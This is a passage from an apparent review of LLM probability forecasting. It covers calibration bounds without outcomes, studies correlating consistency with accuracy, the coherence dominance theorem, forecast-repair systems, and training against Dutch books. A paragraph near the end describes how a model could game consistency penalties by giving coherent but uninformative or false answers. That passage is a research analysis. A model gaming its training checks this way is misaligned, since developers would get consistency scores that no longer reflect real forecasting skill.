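| Jev | news | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Eikos-4B | news | 0.095 | 0.128 |
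| Qwen3.5-4B | news | 0.185 | 0.217 |
| DeBERTa | news | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Eikos-4B | encyclopedia | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | encyclopedia | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| DeBERTa | encyclopedia | 0.032 | 0.050 |

The eighth combination, Jev on the encyclopedia entries, had a bound of zero in a pilot with 200 texts and did not meet the preregistered criterion for collecting more. This result isn't evidence that Jev is well calibrated on those entries.

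The certificates recovered about half to nine tenths of the estimated error, even though the method never sees a correct answer. The simplest version of the method, which fixes its stakes in advance and so tests only the average answers, did about as well. Its certificates ranged from 0.031 to 0.197 and were lower than the main method's in only one of the seven cases. By averaging the answers to each question and checking whether the averages are consistent with each other, an auditor would learn most of what can be proved about systems like these.

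These systems classified texts that already had a correct label, rather than forecasting world events. The method is harder to apply to forecasts, partly because forecasting questions are often related. The certificates first became positive after 170 to 1,580 independent texts, and a thousand related questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand of those texts.

A consistency check also has to assume the right logical relations. In another of Kato's simulations, the auditor assumed that there were only two possible outcomes when there were three, which led to an invalid proof that a perfectly calibrated forecaster had an error of 0.2. The same mistake is easy to make with forecasting questions that look like opposites but aren't.

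Some models' forecasts are also nearly coherent. Changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts by at most 0.0021 would make them coherent on an average stock-day, so even the joint bound for these forecasts is at most 0.0021. A test without outcomes could therefore prove an average calibration error of at most about 0.2 percentage points, even if the true error were 20 points.

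## Do more consistent models forecast more accurately?

More consistent models might tend to be more accurate in practice, even though a forecaster can be consistent and still badly wrong. If so, a consistency score would help people choose between models before outcomes are known. Three studies have looked for this relationship by scoring the same forecasters on both inconsistency and accuracy against outcomes.

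| Study | Forecasters | Questions | Measure of inconsistency | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning | News events and forecasting platforms | Arbitrage profit on ten rules | −0.36 to 0.92, depending on the rule and question set |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 models | Next-day stock returns | Arbitrage profit on all 14 events together | 0.91 (ranks) |
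| FutureSearch | Nine agents | 1,430 questions from BTF-3 | Points moved by a reviewing model | 0.85 (ranks) |

A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores.

### Some rules predict accuracy better than others

Paleka and colleagues computed a correlation for each rule on each set of questions. The table also shows whether a forecaster could satisfy each rule by answering 50% to every question, which helps explain the results.

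| Rule | Does "always 50%" obey it? | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "P or Q" split into P and "Q without P" | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Limits on "P and Q" | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
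| Weighted average of conditional versions | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything breaks the conditional rule, because its answer for "P and Q" should be 50% of 50%, or 25%. On the news questions, the three rules that this forecaster breaks are the ones for which consistency correlates most strongly with accuracy. On the platform questions, the two conditional rules again rank first and second. This is plausibly because a weak forecaster can do well on negation or paraphrase by staying close to 50%, which makes it harder to tell apart from a strong one. That can't be the whole explanation, since the limits on "P and Q" are just as easy to obey and still predicted accuracy fairly well.

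With only a dozen forecasters, the individual correlations are noisy. A correlation of −0.36 would have a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.27, so the negation result on news questions is poor evidence that inconsistency goes with accuracy. The correlation of 0.92 is probably too high, because it is the largest of 20 noisy estimates. But the conditional rules had high correlations on both sets of questions, which would be surprising if it were only luck. When Paleka and colleagues combined all ten rules, the correlations were 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Their second measure, which compares violations with random error, gave 0.85 and 0.66.

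### Why stock returns favour the pattern

Andrews and Sarkar's measure covers every rule that applies to the 14 events, so they didn't have to choose between rules. But they tested forecasts of next-day stock returns, where a link between coherence and accuracy is almost inevitable. These returns are close to unpredictable, so a forecaster can do little better than give each range of returns its usual frequency. A standard bell curve puts about 34% in each of the two middle ranges and 16% in each of the outer ones. These probabilities are perfectly coherent and would have an expected Brier score of 0.205 if returns followed the curve exactly. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216.

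On questions like these, a model loses accuracy mainly by adding errors of its own to the usual frequencies, and incoherence is a direct sign of such errors. If its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 140%, the two errors must total at least 0.4, however likely the event is. This adds at least 0.04 to the expected Brier score on those two questions, twice the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models. But the minimum increase depends on the square of the total's distance from 100%, so it is only 0.000004 if the forecasts add up to 100.4%. Arithmetic alone therefore links large incoherence to inaccuracy, but it can't explain why one nearly coherent model should forecast better than another.

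Memorization could also strengthen the correlation between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar warn that some of the models' training data may cover the dates in the sample. A model that had memorized the actual returns would produce coherent and accurate answers without any forecasting skill.

### The points a reviewer moves

Most of the inconsistencies that interest FutureSearch break no rule of probability. In its example from the coherence section, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The reviewing model would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot. If it changed them to 9% and 1%, the changes would total seven points, or 3.5 points per question. The agent's score is the average change per question over a whole set of questions, and lower is better.

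The review goes through the questions in date order, so it never revises a forecast using questions from a later date. Most questions are unrelated to any others, and the review leaves their forecasts unchanged, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*. The average changes of 0.96 to 2.04 points therefore come from a minority of the questions. If the reviewer revised a quarter of them, those forecasts moved by about four to eight points on average.

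FutureSearch sells forecasts, and its service runs the same review by default, according to *World Modeling*, a page of its product documentation. The company therefore benefits if customers believe that consistency predicts accuracy. It has published its analysis code, which makes the result easier to check.

A more serious problem is that the measure may not be purely about consistency. Logic alone doesn't make 7% for Austria too high. The reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria to prefer 1%, and a reviewer with good general judgment will tend to move bad forecasts further than good ones. An agent's score could then partly measure how far it disagrees with another competent forecaster. That would still be useful, but it would be a different finding from the one in the title of FutureSearch's post, that the best forecasters agree with themselves. The same model could be tested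 by having it revise each forecast without seeing the related questions. If the size of those revisions predicted accuracy just as well, consistency would explain little of the link between score and accuracy. The post doesn't report such a test.

### More pairs separated

On FutureSearch's measure, 26 of the 36 pairs of agents differed by a statistically significant amount, compared with 22 on Brier scores for the same 1,430 questions. The gap was much larger in the stock study, where 101 of 105 pairs differed significantly in incoherence and 32 in Brier score.

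A consistency score has this advantage because it doesn't use outcomes. A Brier score depends partly on luck in how events turn out, which takes many questions to average out. But a measure can be precise without measuring accuracy. For example, the average length of the agents' reasoning would probably separate most of the pairs too.

Ranking models by consistency is also hard to check when their accuracy is similar, which is when the ranking would be most useful. In FutureSearch's test, the four agents behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, a gap too small to separate them reliably with 1,430 questions. The outcomes therefore can't yet confirm or refute a consistency measure's ranking of those four.

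### Is it just general ability?

A model may be both more consistent and more accurate because it is more capable in general. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the correlation they found. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations were much higher for scores on the conditional rule, at 0.92 and 0.71, but only slightly higher for the ten rules combined, at 0.62 and 0.49.

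We can work out how much of each correlation must survive an adjustment for MMLU. Let $a$ be the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, and $b$ the correlation between MMLU errors and the Brier score. The exact answer depends on how closely inconsistency and MMLU errors go together, but when $a$ is larger than $b$ and both are positive, the adjusted correlation can't be lower than

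$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2-b^2}{1-b^2}}$$

| Measure | Platform questions | Lowest possible after adjustment | News questions | Lowest possible after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

MMLU scores therefore can't explain the result for the conditional rule, but they could account for a third or more of the combined result. MMLU measures only part of a model's general ability, so some of the 0.88 may still come from the rest.

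Another reply comes from the stock study, in which GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer and generally stronger models. It must also have been fairly accurate, because with 15 models and a rank correlation of 0.9143 between coherence and accuracy, the model ranked first on one can't rank below seventh on the other, barring ties. So at least one model's coherence had little to do with its general ability. But Andrews and Sarkar caution that they haven't shown that the models would rank in the same order with different prompts.

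### Small samples and extreme cases

A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.97 for a rank correlation of 0.91 among 15 models, and about 0.4 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.85 among nine agents. These intervals are too narrow because the approximation treats the models as unrelated. Ten of the 15 models in the stock study come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and some of FutureSearch's nine agents are the same model running in different software.

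A few very good or very bad models can also account for most of a correlation. In FutureSearch's test, the agent built on Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both consistency and accuracy, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 ranked last on both. The rank correlation is 0.85 across all nine agents but 0.68 without these two. If consistency and accuracy were unrelated, seven agents would still show a correlation at least that far from zero about 11% of the time. FutureSearch also treats Opus 5's result as provisional, because the model's training data runs to May 2026 and the questions cover May and June. FutureSearch tested for leaked answers and found none.

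Paleka and colleagues excluded every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the correlation between consistency and accuracy.

Evidence from a task other than forecasting suggests that the concern is justified. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that assign probabilities to answers to questions about a text, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. Coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.64, but most of that came from differences between families of models. Among the 14 decoders, the type of network behind most chatbots, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9 out of 100. The three most accurate ranked 10th, 7th and 15th in coherence among all 21 models. Coherence scores would therefore have been little help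 in choosing among models that were already good.

### Evidence from within one model

Comparing answers from the same model avoids the problem that models differ in general ability. Potash did this with the puzzles from the previous section, whose probabilities are known exactly. In each of seven models, direct answers that disagreed more with the model's own step-by-step estimates tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The most incoherent group of direct answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of the most coherent group.

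Part of this is arithmetic again, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Difficulty is another likely cause, because harder puzzles could make a model both less accurate and less consistent. Averaged over the models, the direct answers were off by 0.09 in log-odds on puzzles that stated every number and by 0.69 on those that gave the evidence only in words. On the puzzles built from chains of linked claims, all seven models were also less coherent when the evidence came in words. The signal can still be useful, since a user who wants to know which answers to double-check may not care whether they are doubtful because the question was hard.

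Across Potash's seven models, the rank correlation between average incoherence and average error is also about 0.85, with one exception. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average (0.26), but Gemini's answers were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.73 compared with 0.41 for GLM. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while more of Gemini's stayed the same. Asking each question in several wordings would show this difference, which a single inconsistency score misses.

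### Consistent and wrong

Other studies have found models that are highly consistent but often wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots on eye-test charts on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. On some charts every E pointed the same way, and a reading of one of these charts counted as self-consistent if the chatbot gave the same direction for every letter. Gemini's readings in fast mode were self-consistent 96% of the time, but only 43.0% of its answers across all the E charts were correct. It got 11% of the letters correct on the chart where they all pointed left, 1.4% where they all pointed down and none where they all pointed up. When it was wrong, it usually answered "right".

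Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, presented as the output of a prediction system. For each list, the models chose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. Consistency meant choosing the same phrase each time the same prompt was repeated. Calibration meant using stronger phrases for larger numbers, an unusual definition that doesn't involve outcomes. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency on both tasks. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where it used a few moderate phrases for almost everything.

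The 0.37 rises to 0.57 if certainty is measured by how widely the probabilities are spread instead of by the amount of evidence assumed to support them. In most of the models, raising the temperature improved calibration slightly but made consistency much worse.

The most consistent model can even be the least accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared small models on medical questions. Gemma 2 had the highest average consistency and the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5% depending on the question set. On 77 of 200 exam questions, it chose the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles. Mancoridis and Hitzig likewise found a link between self-consistency and repeated clinical mistakes.

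These studies all test whether a model repeats its answer when given an identical prompt, a reworded question or another copy of the same letter. A model can pass by having a fixed habit. The studies that found strong positive correlations compare answers to different questions that constrain one another. A forecaster that always answers 70% will repeat itself perfectly, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to 140%. In Paleka and colleagues' results, the paraphrase rule is closest to a repetition test, and consistency on it barely correlated with accuracy on news questions (0.13).

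Using different questions isn't always enough. Feng also scored an artificial model that ignored the text and divided its probability equally among the possible answers. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models, but its accuracy was 39.8%. Anyone designing a consistency test can try it on such a model first. If the artificial model scores near the top, the test is only useful for ranking forecasters that other evidence has already shown to be reasonable. FutureSearch accepts this limit for its own measure, on which an agent that answered 50% to everything would get a perfect score.

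FutureSearch argues that frontier agents meet that standard, and that it is hard to be wrong while staying consistent, because many individually defensible forecasts would have to err in a coordinated way. But shared assumptions can easily produce such errors. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI progress, for example, may give probabilities that are too low for many AI milestones but consistent with one another.

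The correlations also come from models that, as far as anyone has reported, were not trained to pass these tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model for consistency could raise its consistency score without improving its forecasts. Making forecasts consistent after the fact can even make them less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model that had not been trained for the task removed every measured violation from a set of forecasts but made their Brier score 4% worse.

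### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfect rank correlation between consistency and accuracy wouldn't show that any of the models is accurate. In the eye-chart test, the four chatbots' fast modes were 100%, 100%, 98% and 96% self-consistent and 97.0%, 76.3%, 64.1% and 43.0% accurate, respectively. The two rankings agree apart from the tie at the top, but someone who saw only that the last chatbot was 96% consistent would have trusted it far too much.

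The same applies to calibration, because if every model in a study became more overconfident by a similar amount, their ranking and the correlation could both stay the same. All three main studies also compared consistency with Brier scores, not with calibration alone. On BTF-2, Grok 4.20 had the best calibration of four agents but the worst Brier score, so a consistency measure that perfectly predicted Brier scores would have ranked the best-calibrated agent last.

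FutureSearch suggests using consistency to decide which agents to trust on questions decades away, and calls it the best signal available today. A consistency score is as easy to compute for 2040 as for next month, but these correlations come only from questions that resolved within days or months. In the measles forecasts described earlier, the more capable models did better at two weeks but worse at twenty, so a consistency score that identified the best forecasters at two weeks would have selected some of the worst at twenty.

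## Does making forecasts consistent make them better?

Editing a model's forecasts until they agree may not improve them, even if consistent models tend to be accurate. But at least one such edit provably improves the total score over a set of related questions.

### An improvement whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event A and 0.6 to its opposite. Taking 0.05 off each makes them add up to one. The table shows the squared errors for A and its opposite, in that order, before and after the change.

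| Forecasts | If A happens | If A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The total falls by 0.005 either way, so the forecaster could have known in advance that the second pair would score better.

De Finetti studied this property for the Brier score, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. Any change to a coherent set makes the total worse in at least one outcome. The theorem covers every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up across questions. Pruss (2021) showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results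 for Proper Scoring Rules*.

For the Brier score, the proof uses the solid shape of coherent forecasts from de Finetti's theorem. Let $f$ be a forecast outside the shape, $g$ the nearest point of the shape, and $v$ any corner. The angle at $g$ between the lines to $f$ and to $v$ is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a short step from $g$ towards $v$ would lead to a point even closer to $f$. It follows that

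$$\lVert f-v\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert g-v\rVert^2 + \lVert f-g\rVert^2$$

The left side is the total squared error of the original forecasts in outcome $v$, and the first term on the right is the total squared error of the repaired forecasts. Repair therefore reduces the total by at least the squared distance between the original and repaired forecasts, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in the example.

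Making a forecast coherent can improve its score by more than the guaranteed minimum. Predd and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although E can't happen without F. Changing both to 0.75, the nearest coherent forecast, improves the score by at least 0.08, and by 0.48 if F happens without E.

### One forecast can still get worse

The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error of each forecast. In the first example, if A happens, the squared error for A alone rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The total falls only because the forecast for the opposite improves by more. Someone who asked only about A would have been better off with the original answer. On average, the change helps that person only if the true chance of A is below 47.5%, and the repair gives no way to tell whether it is.

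Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

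The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, the share of answers on the right side of 50%. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, moved a small model's probabilities for 412 factual statements to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% where this reconciled the probabilities of a statement and its opposite, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where it made the probabilities for two wordings of one statement agree.

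### Repair by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues used their arbitrage measure to build a forecaster called ArbitrageForecaster. It relies on the fact that the bettor's final prices are a coherent set of forecasts. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, these prices are 0.449 and 0.551, almost the same as the repair above. Given a question, ArbitrageForecaster writes one or more related questions, gets forecasts for the original and related questions from a base model, and answers with the repaired forecast for the original.

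ArbitrageForecaster's own answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose the base model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. For the first question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 50% and 60% and answers about 55%. For the second, it combines 60% and 70% and answers about 65%. Repeating the procedure on its own answers narrows such gaps, but when the rule involves two questions, each round doubles the number of base forecasts, so four rounds can take 16.

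Paleka and colleagues ran ArbitrageForecaster for up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. They repaired forecasts using the negation rule, the paraphrase rule, both together, or the weighted-average rule for conditional forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for repair, especially negation, and further rounds helped. They did not become reliably more consistent on other rules or reliably more accurate.

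These were preliminary runs on a model that is now old, but the result makes sense. Under the negation rule, the repair takes the log-odds average of the model's forecast for an event and the forecast implied by its answer for the opposite event. Both forecasts come from the same model, and nothing indicates which one rests on better evidence.

### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues tried to provide that sign. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events like the two winning margins. Each group, including the original question, had about seven questions on average. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, giving its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the group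 and produced a new probability for each question.

They trained the smaller model to minimize a sum of three terms with roughly equal weights:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac13\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac13\,\text{inconsistency} + \tfrac13\,\text{distance from the first forecasts}$$

The Brier term used only the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The other two terms covered the whole group.

The questions came from ForecastBench. The training questions appeared between March 2025 and mid-February 2026 and resolved before March 2026. The 1,587 test questions appeared between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the release of both models. Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites so the forecasters couldn't look up a price. But they relied on a search company's date filters, and Goel and colleagues found such filters unreliable. A leaked answer in any of the group's seven or so searches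 could have helped the final forecast, which would exaggerate the gain over a single search.

The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. Violations fell by 89% for the negation rule, 90% for sets of alternatives, and 83% for nested chains. The table compares this system with simpler methods and with versions that each lack one component. "Totals" combines the rules that require probabilities to add up to one, and negative numbers are improvements.

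| Method | Brier score | Violations: totals | Violations: nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told the rules but shown no reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Full system without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
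| Full system without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The two methods that achieved perfect consistency either barely changed accuracy or reduced it. Including reasoning in the trained model's input made the largest difference. With only questions and probabilities, the model did no better than the geometric repair. That version could also have learned to correct GPT-5.1's typical overconfidence or underconfidence, so better calibration alone probably doesn't explain most of the 9.3% improvement.

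Consistency doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Dropping the inconsistency term left the Brier score about the same (p = 0.70), as did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original one (p = 0.78). The improvement seems to come from combining evidence from several searches and from training on outcomes. GPT-5.1 gained 5.8% without training once it could read the reasoning, which suggests that combining evidence accounts for much of the improvement. The full system's lead over a plain average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Yuan and colleagues have good evidence that a system can become much more consistent without losing accuracy, which matters to anyone who has to act on several forecasts at once. Their evidence that consistency made the forecasts more accurate is much weaker.

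Their figures also show that the improvement guaranteed by the theorem may not reach the original questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on those questions and 0.176 on their opposites, an average of 0.164. The two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than one. Splitting each gap equally between the two forecasts would have lowered the average score to about 0.152, as the theorem requires. But when two forecasts add up to one, their squared errors are equal, so both scores would have been about 0.152, which is no improvement on the original questions.

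### Small gains from a reviewing model

FutureSearch's review of related questions, which the previous section described as a measure of consistency, also produces revised forecasts. FutureSearch scored these against outcomes and found that all nine agents' Brier scores improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031.

Four of the gains were statistically significant on their own: 0.0031 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.0027 and 0.0017 for two agents built on GPT-5.5, and 0.0026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With nine tests, one or two results just under the usual threshold of 0.05 could be due to chance, but two of these had p-values below 0.001. The smallest gain, for Claude Opus 5, is too small to distinguish from chance. It may also depend on a clean-up step, in which FutureSearch corrected eight revisions where the reviewer had recorded a different number from the one it reached in its reasoning. A single error of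 that kind can change an agent's score by about 0.0004.

Even the largest gain is less than a quarter of the 0.014 that Yuan and colleagues achieved, though the two methods were applied to different forecasters and questions. The gain is small partly because the review leaves most forecasts unchanged. On those it changed, the average gain was 0.0048. According to FutureSearch, the review costs a few dollars per benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the agents' research.

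The least consistent agents improved most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between how far the review moved an agent's forecasts and how much its score improved. We would expect this if inconsistency caused the errors, but also if the reviewer were simply a good second forecaster, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants better forecasts, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to train a model for consistency.

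### Consistency as a training target

A computer can calculate a Dutch book's profit without knowing any outcomes, so a developer could penalize a model for that profit during training, on as many questions as the developer can generate. Andrews proposes this penalty, along with similar ones for inconsistent choices, and suggests having a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to fail. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their linear program as a reward for a whole set of answers. They point out that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 stock-return events together, so training might teach a model to consider the related events when a user asks about only one. Neither paper tests its proposal.

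Dragonevskiy gives a reason why ordinary training may never remove inconsistency between wordings. Suppose half of a model's training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first author wrote 75% of the formal texts and 25% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 75% when asked formally and 25% when asked informally. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at 25 cents and sell it at 75, making 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't help, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly. Only a training objective that compares answers across wordings can remove the inconsistency.

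A model could game consistency checks because every coherent set of answers receives a penalty of zero, however inaccurate it is. For example, a model could treat every basic event as an independent coin flip, giving 50% to each, 25% to any two together and 75% to at least one of two. Its answers would pass the conditional rule, which catches a model that gives 50% to everything, but they would contain no information about the world. A model that assigned 100% to one coherent but false account of events would pass too. Paleka and colleagues suggest countering such gaming with an adversary that searches for new checks. This would make it harder to pass by learning a few specific checks, but it couldn't distinguish the coin-flip model from a good forecaster, because no Dutch book exists against either.

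*Position* (2026), which argues for training on self-consistency, acknowledges the same problem. It recommends combining consistency with other training objectives, or training on consistency afterwards while limiting how much the model's behavior can change.

### What happened when a model trained against Dutch books

Dragonevskiy tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a tiny model by current standards, using factual statements, such as one mountain being higher than another. All versions learned to answer factual questions correctly. Some were also penalized when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from their probabilities, either by betting on a statement and its opposite or by betting on the same statement in two question formats. The second experiment added an "anchor", a Brier score on those statements in the bets whose truth was known.

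| Training | Runs | Profit from opposites (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) | Facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% |
| First experiment, with penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Second experiment, with penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated the profit from opposites, which fell from 0.331 to 0.003. This means that the sum of the two probabilities was originally off from 100% by 66 percentage points, and with the penalty it was off by less than one point. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent at the expense of accuracy, which fell to chance on questions that required chaining facts together. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave 50% to everything.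 In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked what was true.

With the anchor, eight of ten runs passed a stability test set in advance, one narrowly missed it and one got clearly worse. The anchor may not be the only reason most runs passed, because the second experiment also kept the best of several versions of the model saved during each run. It used a weaker penalty too, although four further runs with the anchor and the original penalty also stayed accurate on average.

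A separate test trained the model with the anchor but without the penalty. The profit from opposites fell from 0.282 to 0.118, but the profit from two formats did not fall. The penalty therefore had an effect that training on the truth alone did not. On a larger model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs with both the anchor and the penalty still collapsed. Four later runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but that is too few to conclude that the problem is solved.

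### Keeping outcomes in the objective

In principle, a developer can make forecasts both consistent and accurate. The dominance theorem implies that the forecasts with the best expected Brier score are coherent, so a penalty for incoherence needn't pull a model away from them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find those forecasts, as the collapsed runs show. Training has to use outcomes to move a model towards the right coherent forecasts.

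Training on outcomes alone seems to make forecasts somewhat more consistent. Yuan and colleagues' system removed about half of the violations of the rules about totals even without the inconsistency term. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding only correct answers and well-judged probabilities. The model's accuracy, calibration and consistency on long-range questions all improved. In their experiments, rewarding accuracy alone worsened calibration, and using only the Brier score led the model to explore too little on hard questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every version trained on outcomes with a proper score had a better Brier score and ECE than the original model.

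Adding a consistency penalty is also likely to make consistency a worse guide to accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' versions with and without the inconsistency term were about equally accurate, but the remaining violations were roughly three and a half times as large in the version without it. Ranking the two by consistency would therefore have wrongly suggested a large difference in accuracy.

A consistency penalty is most attractive for long-range questions, but it is also hardest to anchor there. A developer could train a model on outcomes for next month's questions and on consistency alone for questions about 2040. That would resemble Dragonevskiy's first experiment, in which the model learned the truth about some statements while the penalty applied to others, and half of the runs collapsed. Yuan and colleagues' third term keeps forecasts close to the model's original ones. Using such a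 term for the 2040 questions would stop the forecasts from all drifting to 50%, but it would also preserve any error that the original forecasts shared.
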